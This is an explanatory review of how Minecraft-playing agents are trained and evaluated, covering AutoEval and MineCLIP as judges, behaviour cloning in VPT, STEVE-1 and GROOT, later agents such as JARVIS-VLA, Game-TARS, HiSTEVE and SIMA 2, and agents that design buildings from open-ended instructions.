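Zheng and colleagues report that AutoEval has 91.5% alignment with human ratings. They collected 500 attempts by agents and people at 60 tasks and recruited 20 expert Minecraft players as judges. The players watched pairs of attempts at the same task and said whether one was better, the two were tied, or both were bad. The researchers kept only the 236 pairs with a clear winner. AutoEval scored both attempts in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as its choice.

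| Heading | F1 on pairs with a clear winner | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84.0 | 0.78 |
| Action control | 96.0 | 0.76 |
| Error recognition | 86.0 | 0.68 |
| Creative attempts | 100.0 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Material usage | 91.0 | 0.70 |

The 91.5 is the average of the six F1 scores in the middle column, not the share of attempts on which AutoEval and people gave the same verdict. The lowest of the six scores, 84.0, is for the most important question, whether the agent got further with the task.

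The comparison is also easier because the test leaves out ties and pairs of bad attempts. In practice, a judge often has to compare two poor attempts, because most current agents fail at many of these tasks.

The last column gives the Pearson correlation from a separate test with 227 ratings of single attempts, which were not selected this way. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Creativity has the highest F1 but the lowest correlation. One likely reason is that agents rarely do anything creative, so few pairs had a clear winner for creativity, and those few were easy to judge.

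Zheng and colleagues also found that when two people scored the same attempt, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. AutoEval's 0.78 and 0.63 are only slightly lower. People disagree a good deal about what is creative, so no judge could match all of them closely. The small gap between AutoEval's correlations and those between people is the strongest evidence for AutoEval, stronger than the 91.5%.

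### Why MineCLIP does worse here

Zheng and colleagues ran MineCLIP and three versions of AutoEval on the same 236 pairs. One version uses GPT-4o, and the other two use the open models MiniCPM and JarvisVLA. These are their F1 scores by type of task.

| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
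| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP's average of 34.6 is surprisingly low given its scores of 97 to 100 in its own paper, but the two tests measure different abilities. Fan and colleagues had MineCLIP separate successes from failures, and on their four tasks a success contains something that a failure usually lacks, such as an ocean. Zheng and colleagues had it judge which of two attempts at the same task was better. Two agents looking for a village may both walk through similar grassland, and both videos then match the sentence describing the task about equally well. MineCLIP was trained to tell which sentence goes with a video, and this training did not teach it to tell a good attempt from a mediocre one.

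The tasks are also harder. Crafting happens in menus, where the important detail may be a small icon, and MineCLIP processes only 16 frames at a time. The earlier test also used a threshold fitted to each task, which a comparison of two attempts doesn't have. MineCLIP did as well as GPT-4o only in the mining category, where the target is a visible block.

These differences explain why MineCLIP might do no better than guessing, which would score about 50, but not why it scored 0 for exploring and 11 for survival. MineCLIP may have consistently scored the worse attempts higher in these categories, for instance because an agent that stands still in front of something relevant keeps a high score. These categories may also have had very few pairs, since 236 pairs over five categories average 47 each.

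GPT-4o was worse at judging crafting than either of the two open models. A good average score therefore doesn't make a model a reliable judge of every kind of task, and a benchmark with many crafting tasks might do better with a different model.

### Errors that better agreement can hide

The robot tests by Lee and colleagues and by Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that these problems aren't specific to Minecraft or GPT-4o. Gumbsch and colleagues found a tendency to report success too early. This would be a serious bias in a judge of open-ended tasks, because unfinished work, such as a half-built house, can look a lot like the finished result.

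Zheng and colleagues designed their software so that researchers can use AutoEval's scores as rewards. An agent trained this way would have the same evaluator in training and testing, as MineDojo's agents did on the creative tasks. The agreement figures come from attempts by people and by agents that hadn't trained on AutoEval's scores, so they don't show how well AutoEval would evaluate an agent that had.

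MCU relies on GPT-4o to write the starting conditions and the criteria as well as to score the agent. Zheng and colleagues argue that using one model throughout makes the evaluation more consistent than using many crowd workers. But a single error about the game could then affect every stage. If GPT-4o had wrongly learned that a wooden pickaxe can mine diamonds, it might give the agent a wooden pickaxe, write criteria that call for a diamond, and mark the agent down for not getting one.

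## Training agents on recorded play, and how well they follow instructions

An agent can learn to play without a reward or a judge if it has recordings of people playing. In behaviour cloning, it learns to predict what those people did next, and most agents that play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse begin their training this way. Recordings that include both the players' actions and a matching instruction are hard to find.

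### The behaviour-cloning loss

For a recording of T steps with the instruction l, the loss that training tries to reduce is

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy network and o₁, …, oₜ are the observations up to step t. This policy is P(a|s,l) with the history of observations in place of the state, since the agent sees only its screen. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gave the action a probability of 0.01, the step adds 4.6.

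The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings. Suppose players in the field with one tree and one sheep chopped the tree in seven recordings and sheared the sheep in three, and nobody noted why. If p is the probability of chopping, the loss is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The cloned agent will therefore chop 70% of the time, regardless of what a user wants. If the chopping recordings are labeled "get some wood" and the shearing recordings "get some wool", a policy that uses the labels can reduce the loss to zero. Instructions enter training only through these labels, and nothing checks whether the agent then follows them.

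### VPT: working out the missing actions

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at OpenAI, recovered the players' actions from ordinary gameplay videos in four steps:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. The best results came from 1,962 hours of this play.
2. They trained an *inverse dynamics model*, p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), to work out each action from the frames before and after it. If the view swings left between two frames, for instance, the player must have moved the mouse left. On new recordings the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
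3. They found about 270,000 hours of video online and kept some 70,000 hours of ordinary play, without channel logos or the player's face. The model then filled in the actions.
4. They trained a policy by behaviour cloning on these inferred actions.

The inverse dynamics model's task is easier than the policy's because it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. A policy has to predict the next action from the past alone, which requires inferring what the player intends. On the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as behaviour cloning.

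VPT's agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, as a human player would, which makes learning by trial and error almost hopeless. To get one log, an agent already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of pressing it at each step would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The cloned policy learned to cut down trees, turn logs into planks, and turn planks into a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44.

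Further training on narrower recordings, such as people's first minutes in a new world, enabled the agent to progress as far as making stone tools. Reinforcement learning then produced an agent that could make diamond tools, which take a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. None of these agents accepts an instruction, because their policy π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) depends only on observations and not on an instruction l.

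### STEVE-1: labelling play with what it achieved

Training VPT to follow instructions by plain behaviour cloning would require labelling a large number of recordings with sentences. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this work by using MineCLIP, MineDojo's reward model, to label the recordings with their outcomes.

Suppose a player wanders about for ten seconds and then shears a sheep. The method takes the 16 frames that show the shearing, has MineCLIP turn them into an embedding z, and records z as the goal of all the steps leading up to it. It then picks a later moment at random and does the same for the next stretch of play. This is the hindsight method described earlier, except that the goal is now an embedding of a video clip, so nobody has to supply a function that decides which goals a state satisfies. Lifshitz and colleagues continued VPT's training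 on these recordings with the loss

−log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ)

The resulting policy pursues outcomes given as video embeddings. A second, much smaller network, called the *prior*, translates the embedding of a sentence y into the embedding of a clip that might show its result. Together they give

p(τ|y) = p(z|y) × p(τ|z)

so the agent first draws a goal z that suits the sentence and then acts to reach it. The policy learned from 54 million frames, or about a month of play. The prior started from only 2,000 hand-labelled clips, each under a second long, which Lifshitz and colleagues supplemented with 8,000 sentences from a language model and with similar clips that MineCLIP found. The computing cost $60.

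Even so, the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. To correct this, Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal in 10% of training cases, so the same network could also predict actions without one. When the agent plays, it combines both sets of scores for the possible actions:

score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it

Suppose that without a goal, attacking scores 0 and walking scores 2.5, and that the goal "chop a tree" changes these scores to 1 and 2. The goal shifts both scores in the right direction, but the agent would still walk 73% of the time. With λ = 3, attacking scores 4 and walking 0.5, so the agent attacks 97% of the time. Fang and colleagues later used the same formula on robot policies, with ω = 1 + λ.

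STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Lifshitz and colleagues scored some tasks by counting logs, seeds or dirt, or by measuring the distance travelled. For the rest, they used the closest match between the attempt and the goal according to MineCLIP. MineCLIP also supplied the goals in training, so these scores deserve less trust. The agent is meant for short tasks. Its goals cover less than a second of video, which is enough to show a sheep losing its wool but not the construction of a house. For crafting and building, it did much better when given a sequence of simpler prompts.

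### GROOT: a video as the instruction

*GROOT* (2023) takes its instruction as a video of the desired behaviour instead of text. An encoder turns the video into a point in a learned space of goals, and the policy uses that point to choose its actions. Training needs gameplay videos but no text labels. On a set of Minecraft tasks called SkillForge, GROOT won 70% of its comparisons with the best earlier general agent.

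GROOT's policy is P(a|s,v), where the instruction v is a video, so its results provide little evidence about how well agents understand sentences.

### What imitation inherits from its data

A cloned policy reproduces its recordings, including the unwanted parts, most obviously habits. For example, the *Game-TARS* agent pressed the space bar to jump even when the prompt named another key.

Repetition causes a related problem. The same agent learned from more than 20,000 hours of play in many games, and in these recordings more than 90% of actions are identical to the one before, because players hold keys down. A policy can therefore match much of the recording by copying its own last action, without learning when to change. *Game-TARS* reduces the weight of repeated actions in the loss to

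ω = (1/2)^(k−1)

where k is the number of steps for which the action has stayed the same. A key held for ten steps then counts for just under 2 instead of 10. This lowered the policy's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions from 59% to 47%. But when only predictions that differed from the previous action were counted, accuracy rose from 12% to 39%, and success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. The worse imitator was the better player, so a low cloning loss is an unreliable sign of a capable agent.

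Labels can also misdescribe the play. If a player digging a shelter happens to strike coal, a hindsight label makes the whole episode an example of how to find coal. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind noticed the same problem when players described their own recordings afterwards. For part of its data, it therefore had one person watch and give instructions while another played, so that the instructions always came before the actions and caused them.

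If the recorder logs key presses slightly late, each action is paired with a frame that already shows its effect, and the policy can learn to infer what the player has just done instead of deciding what to do. *Game-TARS* corrects the delay by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and matching its movements to the recorded mouse movements.

Skilled players seldom make the mistakes that an agent makes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from them. An agent that puts a plank in the wrong slot of the crafting grid may be in a situation that no demonstrator ever faced.

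### How the early agents compared

Zheng and colleagues tested these agents on 35 tasks from their MCU benchmark, 30 of them atomic and five combining several steps. Each agent attempted the easy version of each task from 30 random starts. The agents included two versions of VPT, one trained only by behaviour cloning (BC) and one trained further by reinforcement learning (RL) to obtain diamonds. STEVE-1 received text, GROOT received a video, and neither version of VPT received instructions.

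The scores measure task progress from 0 to 1, as judged by GPT-4o through AutoEval. Partial progress counts, so they aren't success rates. Several published category averages don't match the individual task scores, so the averages below are recalculated from the task scores.

| Category (five tasks each) | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
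| Tool use | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Combat | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Combined tasks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All 35 tasks | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The VPT columns serve as a control because they show how far an agent gets without knowing the task. VPT (BC) had the best average for navigation, where walking around as players usually do is often enough to find a forest or a village. Over all 35 tasks, VPT (BC) scored 0.35, against 0.43 for STEVE-1, which started from VPT and was given the instruction. So most of STEVE-1's score could have come from ordinary habits of play in a scene already set up for the task. The mining tasks are better evidence that STEVE-1 used its instructions, since it scored 0.85 for dirt and 0.95 for grass, compared with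 0.30 and 0.50 for VPT (BC).

Rewarding VPT for obtaining diamonds improved the behaviour that led to them but made it worse at other tasks. VPT (RL) scored 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch, an early step towards diamonds, while no other agent scored above 0.45. But it did worse than VPT (BC) in navigation, tool use, mining and combat, and it scored 0.00 both for dyeing and shearing a sheep and for tilling soil and planting seeds. It scored only 0.15 for mining diamond ore, half the score of VPT (BC). In that task the agent may start with a pickaxe and with ore nearby, unlike in the long games in which it learned.

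Zheng and colleagues also tested GROOT on the easy and hard versions of six tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Build a nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Make a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With ten attempts per version, the small differences mean little, but the drop in success at sleeping in a bed is more informative. In the hard version, where the bed was inside a furnished house, GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest or walked out of the door, which suggests that it hadn't learned the skill reliably.

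### Starting from a vision-language model

VPT learned about Minecraft only from video. Later agents start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and images what a sheep is and what shears are for. *JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned one such model, Qwen2-VL, into a player by reassigning 51 rarely used tokens in its vocabulary, 22 to mouse control and 29 to keys and similar inputs. The model therefore produces actions in the same way that it produces words.

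The model was first trained on about 277,000 questions and answers about Minecraft, then on captioning screenshots and pointing out objects in them. It then learned to predict players' actions from a screenshot and an instruction. The table shows average success rates for versions of the model with different earlier training. Every version received the same final training on recordings of the test tasks, with more than 100 recordings per task.

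| Preparation of the model | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 84% | 60% | 7% |
| Imitation of play on other tasks | 75% | 86% | 65% | 29% |
| Questions, captions and pointing (JARVIS-VLA) | 88% | 95% | 77% | 70% |

Studying the game without playing it thus helped more than imitating additional play. JARVIS-VLA used 21% as much recorded play as the version in the middle row. Practice at pointing out objects helped the most. This makes sense for smelting, where the agent has to move small icons into the right slots of a furnace menu.

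Li, Wang and colleagues also compare JARVIS-VLA with VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT, and list much lower success rates for these older agents. Most of those figures are the same as MCU's task-progress scores, so the comparison seems to mix success rates with partial credit. Partial credit usually raises an agent's score, so the real gap in success may be larger. But since JARVIS-VLA had recordings of every test task, its high scores don't measure how well it handles instructions it has never practised.

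*Game-TARS*, from October 2025, relies on scale instead. Its training data covered about 500 games, along with documents, screenshots, and recordings of other computer work such as programming. Adding data from other games to the Minecraft data raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and then adding images, text and other computer work raised it to 72%.

Many of its players thought aloud while they played, and the agent learned to produce similar thoughts between actions. To keep only useful thoughts, the researchers had the agent generate a thought at each difficult step and then predict the next action. They kept the thought if the prediction matched what the player had done. In Minecraft, the agent succeeded 63% of the time when it thought only at key moments, 55% when it didn't think, and 45% when it thought at every step. Thinking at every step hurt partly because the agent sometimes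 concluded that it had already reached its goal, and stopped.

### HiSTEVE's planner and completion detector

Cloned policies are also weak at long tasks because they have no lasting record of what they have done and what remains. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a planner that chooses the next small task and a policy that carries it out.

The planner, GPT-4o, receives the final goal, recent screenshots and notes on progress. It has to choose from a list of task types that the policy can handle, such as mining or crafting an item. For each type, the list specifies when it applies, what success and failure look like on the screen, and how many steps the policy may take. The planner fills in the details, and the system turns its choice into a fixed sentence. If the goal needs several logs, the planner splits the work into separate short attempts and subtracts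 the logs already seen in the inventory.

The policy is a vision-language-action model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It receives the sentence and the current image and acts 20 times a second. The same mouse movement turns the camera in the open world but moves a cursor in a menu, so Tang and colleagues gave the model separate symbols for the two actions and separate settings for some of its internal layers. These changes raised its success rate on one benchmark from 41.1% to 80.7%.

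The planner also needs a signal that a small task is finished, because the policy can stop too early or carry on long enough to undo its work. A third model, the *completion detector*, uses the last 0.8 seconds of play and the policy's internal activity to estimate the probability that the task is complete. If this probability exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the policy stops. The system then checks the screen, for instance to see whether the item is in the inventory, before it moves on, tries again or makes a new plan.

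In a test with equal numbers of finished and unfinished tasks, the detector was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this, and 69.8% for GPT-4o. The detector learned from recordings of mining, killing, crafting and smelting, in which a program could find the moment of completion from changes in the game. This method could not label the moment when a house is finished.

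### Rewards return for tasks that a program can check

The policy's training has three stages, and the last of them uses a reward:

1. **World knowledge.** The model learns facts about Minecraft from questions, captions and screenshots, mostly the data published with JARVIS-VLA.
2. **Imitation.** It learns by behaviour cloning from VPT's recordings, JARVIS-VLA's recordings, and scripted examples of recipes that the recordings lack.
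3. **Reinforcement learning.** It attempts tasks itself, and a program scores the outcome.

The third stage is there because imitation left the policy unreliable in menus, where one small slip can ruin a recipe. For a task such as obtaining an item g, the program compares the number of these items in the inventory now, Nₜ(g), with the number at the start:

success if Nₜ(g) − N₀(g) ≥ δ

where δ is the number required. Breaking a block without picking it up doesn't count, and neither does crafting an item and leaving it in the menu. For tasks in menus there is also a dense reward,

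rₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + R × (1 at the first success, otherwise 0)

where R is the bonus for success and Φ measures progress, such as whether the right materials are in the right slots. This resembles the safeguard described earlier for bread crumbs, so the agent can't earn more by repeating a step or staying where it is.

The policy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training compares their scores. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 standard deviations from the mean. Training makes the actions in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely. Because a failed attempt may have begun well, the method also finds moments when a successful and a failed attempt were in matching situations and trains the policy to prefer what the successful one did next.

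Tang and colleagues considered having a vision-language model score the attempts but chose the game's own data because of "cost and efficiency". The agent uses this data only during training; once finished, it sees only the screen. Scoring with game data limits the third stage to tasks whose success the data can confirm. An inventory count can confirm that the agent collected three logs, for example, but not that it built a good house.

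After imitation learning, the SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on tasks made up of a starting state, an instruction and a verification function, much like MineDojo's programmatic tasks. Some tasks came from people who explored a game and suggested things to do. For others, the team ran the verification functions over existing recordings to find where players had achieved something, then paired each achievement with an earlier saved state. Commercial games don't reveal their internal data, so a verification function may have to look for a message on the screen. In separate self-improvement experiments, the team used Gemini as the judge instead.

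### What each part of HiSTEVE contributes

Tang and colleagues measured success on three sets of tasks. MineStudio Bench has 20 short tasks, five each for mining, killing, crafting and smelting. The OpenHA benchmark, from an earlier project that also produced several agents, covers tasks in the open world, menus and combat. LongBench has 14 long tasks, for which the agent receives only the final goal.

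| Version of the agent | MineStudio Bench | OpenHA | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4% | 29.5% | 7.1% |
| With world knowledge | 65.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| With world knowledge and reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% |
| The same, handing back control after a fixed time | 81.2% | 37.8% | 10.7% |
| Full HiSTEVE | 85.0% | 37.4% | 25.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 15.6 percentage points on MineStudio Bench but only 2.4 on OpenHA and nothing on LongBench. By contrast, the planner's checks and memory made little difference on short tasks but more than doubled the number of successes on long ones. Better control and better organisation therefore seem to solve different problems. The planner dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better on the long tasks.

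The 85.0% success rate comes from 51 successes in 60 attempts, three for each task. With so few attempts, the true rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%. Crafting was the weakest category at 66.7%.

Tang and colleagues describe HiSTEVE's results on short tasks as state of the art, but they don't compare it with Game-TARS. Both papers report results for open-world, menu and combat tasks, though their task sets may differ.

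| Agent | *Game-TARS* test: open world / menus / combat | OpenHA test: open world / menus / combat |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% / 0.8% / 3.6% | 10.1% / 0.7% / 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% / 3.2% / 3.9% | 8.4% / 0.0% / 4.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% / 25.1% / 18.5% | 31.0% / 25.3% / 18.3% |
| HiSTEVE | – | 46.0% / 27.2% / 39.0% |
| Game-TARS, 7B model | 50.4% / 39.1% / 38.1% | – |
| Game-TARS, main model | 72.0% / 55.4% / 66.1% | – |

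The older agents score almost the same in both tests, so the tests are probably about equally hard. If so, the main version of Game-TARS is well ahead of HiSTEVE. The 7B version is a fairer comparison because it started from the same Qwen model as HiSTEVE, and it leads clearly only in menus. JARVIS-VLA succeeded 70% to 95% of the time on average when it had recordings of the test tasks, but no more than 31% of the time on these broader sets.

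### Instructions and worlds the agent has not seen

*Game-TARS* tests its agent on more than 800 Minecraft tasks, which it describes as unseen. The random seeds were chosen to give the agent starting environments it hadn't encountered. But the agent had already trained on a great deal of Minecraft, so the test mainly measures how well it uses familiar skills in new places.

The SIMA Team excluded Minecraft from SIMA 2's gameplay training, then tested the agent on 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks, with 15 starting conditions each. SIMA 2 had some success at 26 of the tasks, including mining coal and fighting zombies. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. SIMA 2 builds on Gemini, whose training data certainly included text about Minecraft, so the agent was new to playing the game but not to its rules.

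For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of 16 tasks. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that was also new to the agent, newcomers completed about 32% of 25 tasks. The tasks are hard for beginners, but people improve within two or three tasks. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

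Knowledge alone isn't enough for a model to play games well. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model SIMA 2 is based on, completed 3.2% of a set of tasks in the games SIMA 2 had trained on, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. With that training, SIMA 2 performed close to the level of experienced players in many of these games.

The language model seems to help SIMA 2 with unfamiliar wording. The agent went to the right building when told to find the house "colored like a ripe tomato", and it chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay labels were in English. These are selected examples without success rates, so they don't show how often the agent succeeds.

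*Game-TARS* tested its agent in four browser games that were new to it and compared it with at least four people who had never played them. The agent beat the best human score in two of them, a jumping game and a flying game. It had some help, because the games paused while it computed its next action and its score was the best of at least five runs. These tests are better evidence of skill at unfamiliar games than of instruction-following, since the aim was always a good score or time.

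### How much of the evidence comes from checkable tasks

Nearly all of these results are for tasks with a definite target, and for most of these tasks a program can check whether the agent reached the target.

| Test | Agents | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of free play | VPT | number of items collected or made |
| Early-game tasks | STEVE-1 | item counts and distance, or MineCLIP |
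| MCU, 35 tasks | VPT, STEVE-1, GROOT | GPT-4o, from video |
| MCU, over 800 tasks | Game-TARS | success at tasks chosen for being easy to verify |
| MineStudio Bench and OpenHA | HiSTEVE | success at mining, crafting, combat and similar tasks |
| LongBench | HiSTEVE | whether a final condition holds |
| MineDojo, 50 tasks | SIMA 2 | the simulator's data |
| Commercial games | SIMA 2 | text on the screen, or five human raters |

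LongBench has a group of tasks called "open-ended", which include cooking dinner and obtaining an iron ingot while surviving. HiSTEVE succeeded in 14.3% of attempts at this group. An agent can complete these tasks in many ways, but each task still ends in a condition that is either met or not. The same is true of the chains of tasks that Ju and colleagues built in 2026, which they score entirely with programmed milestones.

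SIMA 2's human raters are the largest exception. The team used them in six games for tasks where an automatic check was hard to write, and collected five ratings per video because raters don't always agree. By this measure, too, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1. But a task that is hard to check automatically can still have a definite target, such as MineDojo's "find an ocean".

Only a few of MCU's 35 tasks, such as making a waterfall and preparing a gift, leave much of the result open. VPT (RL), which never received the instruction, had the highest score for the waterfall (0.25) and tied with STEVE-1 for the highest score for the gift (0.30).

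## Instructions that leave most of the result open

The instruction "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice" gives a subject, a material and a rough size, but countless structures of hundreds of blocks would satisfy it. It is one of 20 instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave to their building agents. They call an open-ended task *creative* if its instruction doesn't fully describe the outcome and could refer to many different, new and complicated ones.

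MineDojo's creative tasks also include "find an ocean", which isn't creative in Zhang and colleagues' sense because the agent has nothing to design.

### Imagining first, then building

Zhang and colleagues split the policy into two parts. An *imaginator* turns the instruction l into g, a description or picture of the finished building. A *controller* then chooses the actions that produce g.

The formula for this comes from ordinary probability. The chance of action a is the sum, over everything the agent might imagine, of the chance of imagining it times the chance of then taking a:

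P(a|s,l) = Σ_g P(g|s,l) P(a|s,g,l)

This holds for any policy that uses an imagined g. Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that g depends on the instruction but not on the state of the world. Writing I for the imaginator and π for the controller gives

P(a|s,l) = Σ_g I(g|l) π(a|s,g,l)

Suppose the instruction is "build a house", and the agent imagines an oak cabin with probability 0.7 and a stone tower with probability 0.3. The controller uses only oak for the cabin and only stone for the tower. The first block is then oak with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

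For later blocks, the formula needs care. It still gives 0.7 for oak when fifty oak blocks are already in place, although by then the agent is clearly building the cabin. An agent that imagined a new house before every block would mix the materials, and its first ten blocks would match only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). The agents instead imagine one building and keep to it. For a whole attempt τ, the formula is therefore

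p(τ|l) = Σ_g I(g|l) p(τ|g,l)

which gives a cabin 70% of the time, a tower 30% of the time, and never a mixture. STEVE-1 also chooses a goal first and then acts to reach it.

The imaginator gives the controller a fixed target from the start. A policy without an imaginator could also be consistent, by matching the style of the half-finished walls, but it would have to design the house while placing the blocks. The two parts can also learn from different data. The imaginator needs captioned pictures but no actions, and the controller needs recordings of construction but no sentences. The imaginator can also produce variety by sampling a different g each time, whereas a Markov reward can't require variety.

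The split works only if g can be built with the available blocks, is detailed enough to follow, and matches what the person wanted. Someone who had a tower in mind will get a cabin 70% of the time, however good the controller is. The imaginator also ignores the state, so it can't adapt a design to the site. This matters for another of the 20 instructions, which asks for an underwater observatory and therefore requires a site with water.

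### Three ways to do it

Zhang and colleagues built three agents on this plan, plus a baseline without imagination. "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, in which a language model reasons in writing before it answers.

| Agent | What it imagines | How it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GPT-4 (baseline) | nothing | GPT-4 writes code from the instruction |
| CoT+GPT-4 | a written design | GPT-4 writes code from the design |
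| Diffusion+GPT-4V | a picture | GPT-4V describes the picture, then writes code |
| Diffusion+BC | a picture | one network turns the picture into blocks, and a behaviour-cloning policy places them |

GPT-4 first answers five questions about the building's general appearance, materials, size, components and special features. In a second round, it writes a program that places the blocks through Mineflayer, a software library for controlling a Minecraft character. If the program causes an error, the conversation starts again. The agent doesn't have to collect materials, but it receives only 2,304 blocks, and the prompt suggests a maximum of 12 blocks in each direction, which limits the size of a building such as a volcano.

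Zhang and colleagues first generate a picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator they trained further on 14,180 captioned images of Minecraft buildings. GPT-4V then takes the picture as input, answers the same kind of questions about it, and writes the code.

The third agent builds from a picture instead of writing code. A network trained on about a million images of buildings estimates a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of blocks from the picture, including the parts that the picture doesn't show. The behaviour-cloning policy, trained on 6 million recorded steps, compares this grid with what is already there. At each step it either chooses one of the grid's 32,768 positions or stops. If it chooses a position, a path-finding routine walks the character to the right place and puts down the block.

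### What the agents built

GPT-4V and people both ranked Diffusion+GPT-4V first and CoT+GPT-4 second. GPT-4V ranked the baseline last, while people ranked Diffusion+BC last.

Comparing CoT+GPT-4 with the baseline gives the clearest test of imagination, because the same model writes the code in both. The written design improved the scores for correctness, complexity, appearance and functionality, but made results less consistent from one instruction to the next. Using a picture instead of text helped only slightly, and didn't improve functionality. The low human ranking of Diffusion+BC suggests that an imagined design is of little use if the controller can't carry it out.

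One instruction asked for a modern-style building made of quartz, glass and lanterns. GPT-4 described a building of about 10 × 10 × 10 blocks with a small garden, a roof terrace and an infinity pool. Zhang and colleagues found that the code never included features such as gardens, towers and pools. Stable Diffusion instead produced an image of a stepped pyramid, which GPT-4V estimated to be about 20 blocks wide and 12 high. If its four tiers are each three blocks high and five blocks narrower than the one below, a solid version would take 2,250 blocks, nearly the whole supply. A stepped pyramid may also not be what most people mean by a modern building.

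The buildings had other faults:

- **Solid houses.** Diffusion+GPT-4V sometimes filled the whole house with blocks. Zhang and colleagues blame GPT-4V's poor grasp of three dimensions and the pictures, which show only the outside.
- **Boxy walls.** GPT-4 and GPT-4V tended to write a simple loop for each wall, which produced square buildings.
- **Holes.** When the path-finding routine couldn't find a way through, the character broke blocks, sometimes in walls it had just built.
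- **Floating blocks.** The grids estimated from pictures contained blocks with nothing to support them, which Diffusion+BC then couldn't place correctly. This agent also chose each material by colour alone, so it often picked the wrong one.

The prompt probably contributed to the first two faults. Its sample program for a house builds a solid 5 × 5 × 5 cube of 125 oak planks. The prompt also includes an instruction to use different loops for different walls. With a better example, the same models might have produced better houses.

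### Whether the results are creative

Zhang and colleagues define creativity as the ability to give "novel and diverse task solutions" that the instruction leaves implicit. None of their scores measures novelty or diversity, so an agent that built the same ice volcano every time could have received the same scores. They illustrate diversity with pictures, but these show only one result per agent for each instruction, and results for different instructions should differ anyway.

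Measuring diversity would require several attempts at the same instruction. If A and B are the sets of blocks in two buildings, lined up at the same corner, one simple measure of the difference between them is

d(A,B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two huts of 100 blocks each that have 60 blocks in common differ by 1 − 60/140 ≈ 0.57. Ten attempts would give 45 pairs to average. Only acceptable buildings should count, since random heaps of blocks would score close to 1. The same hut built in oak and in birch would also get the maximum score of 1, so people would still have to decide which differences matter.

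Judging novelty requires comparing the buildings with those in the training data, and that comparison is also missing. Diverse imaginations also don't guarantee diverse buildings, since the controller could turn both a domed palace and a castle with turrets into a box. Zhang and colleagues call the finished buildings relatively simple.

### Scoring creativity directly

Later building agents also made a plan before placing blocks. In *APT* (2024), a language model produces Minecraft blueprints from text and reference images. Sakana AI's *Dreaming in Voxels* describes models that were trained on billions of Minecraft blocks and generate worlds directly as blocks. Such a model could avoid the errors of reconstructing a building from a picture, but an agent in the game would still have to place each block.

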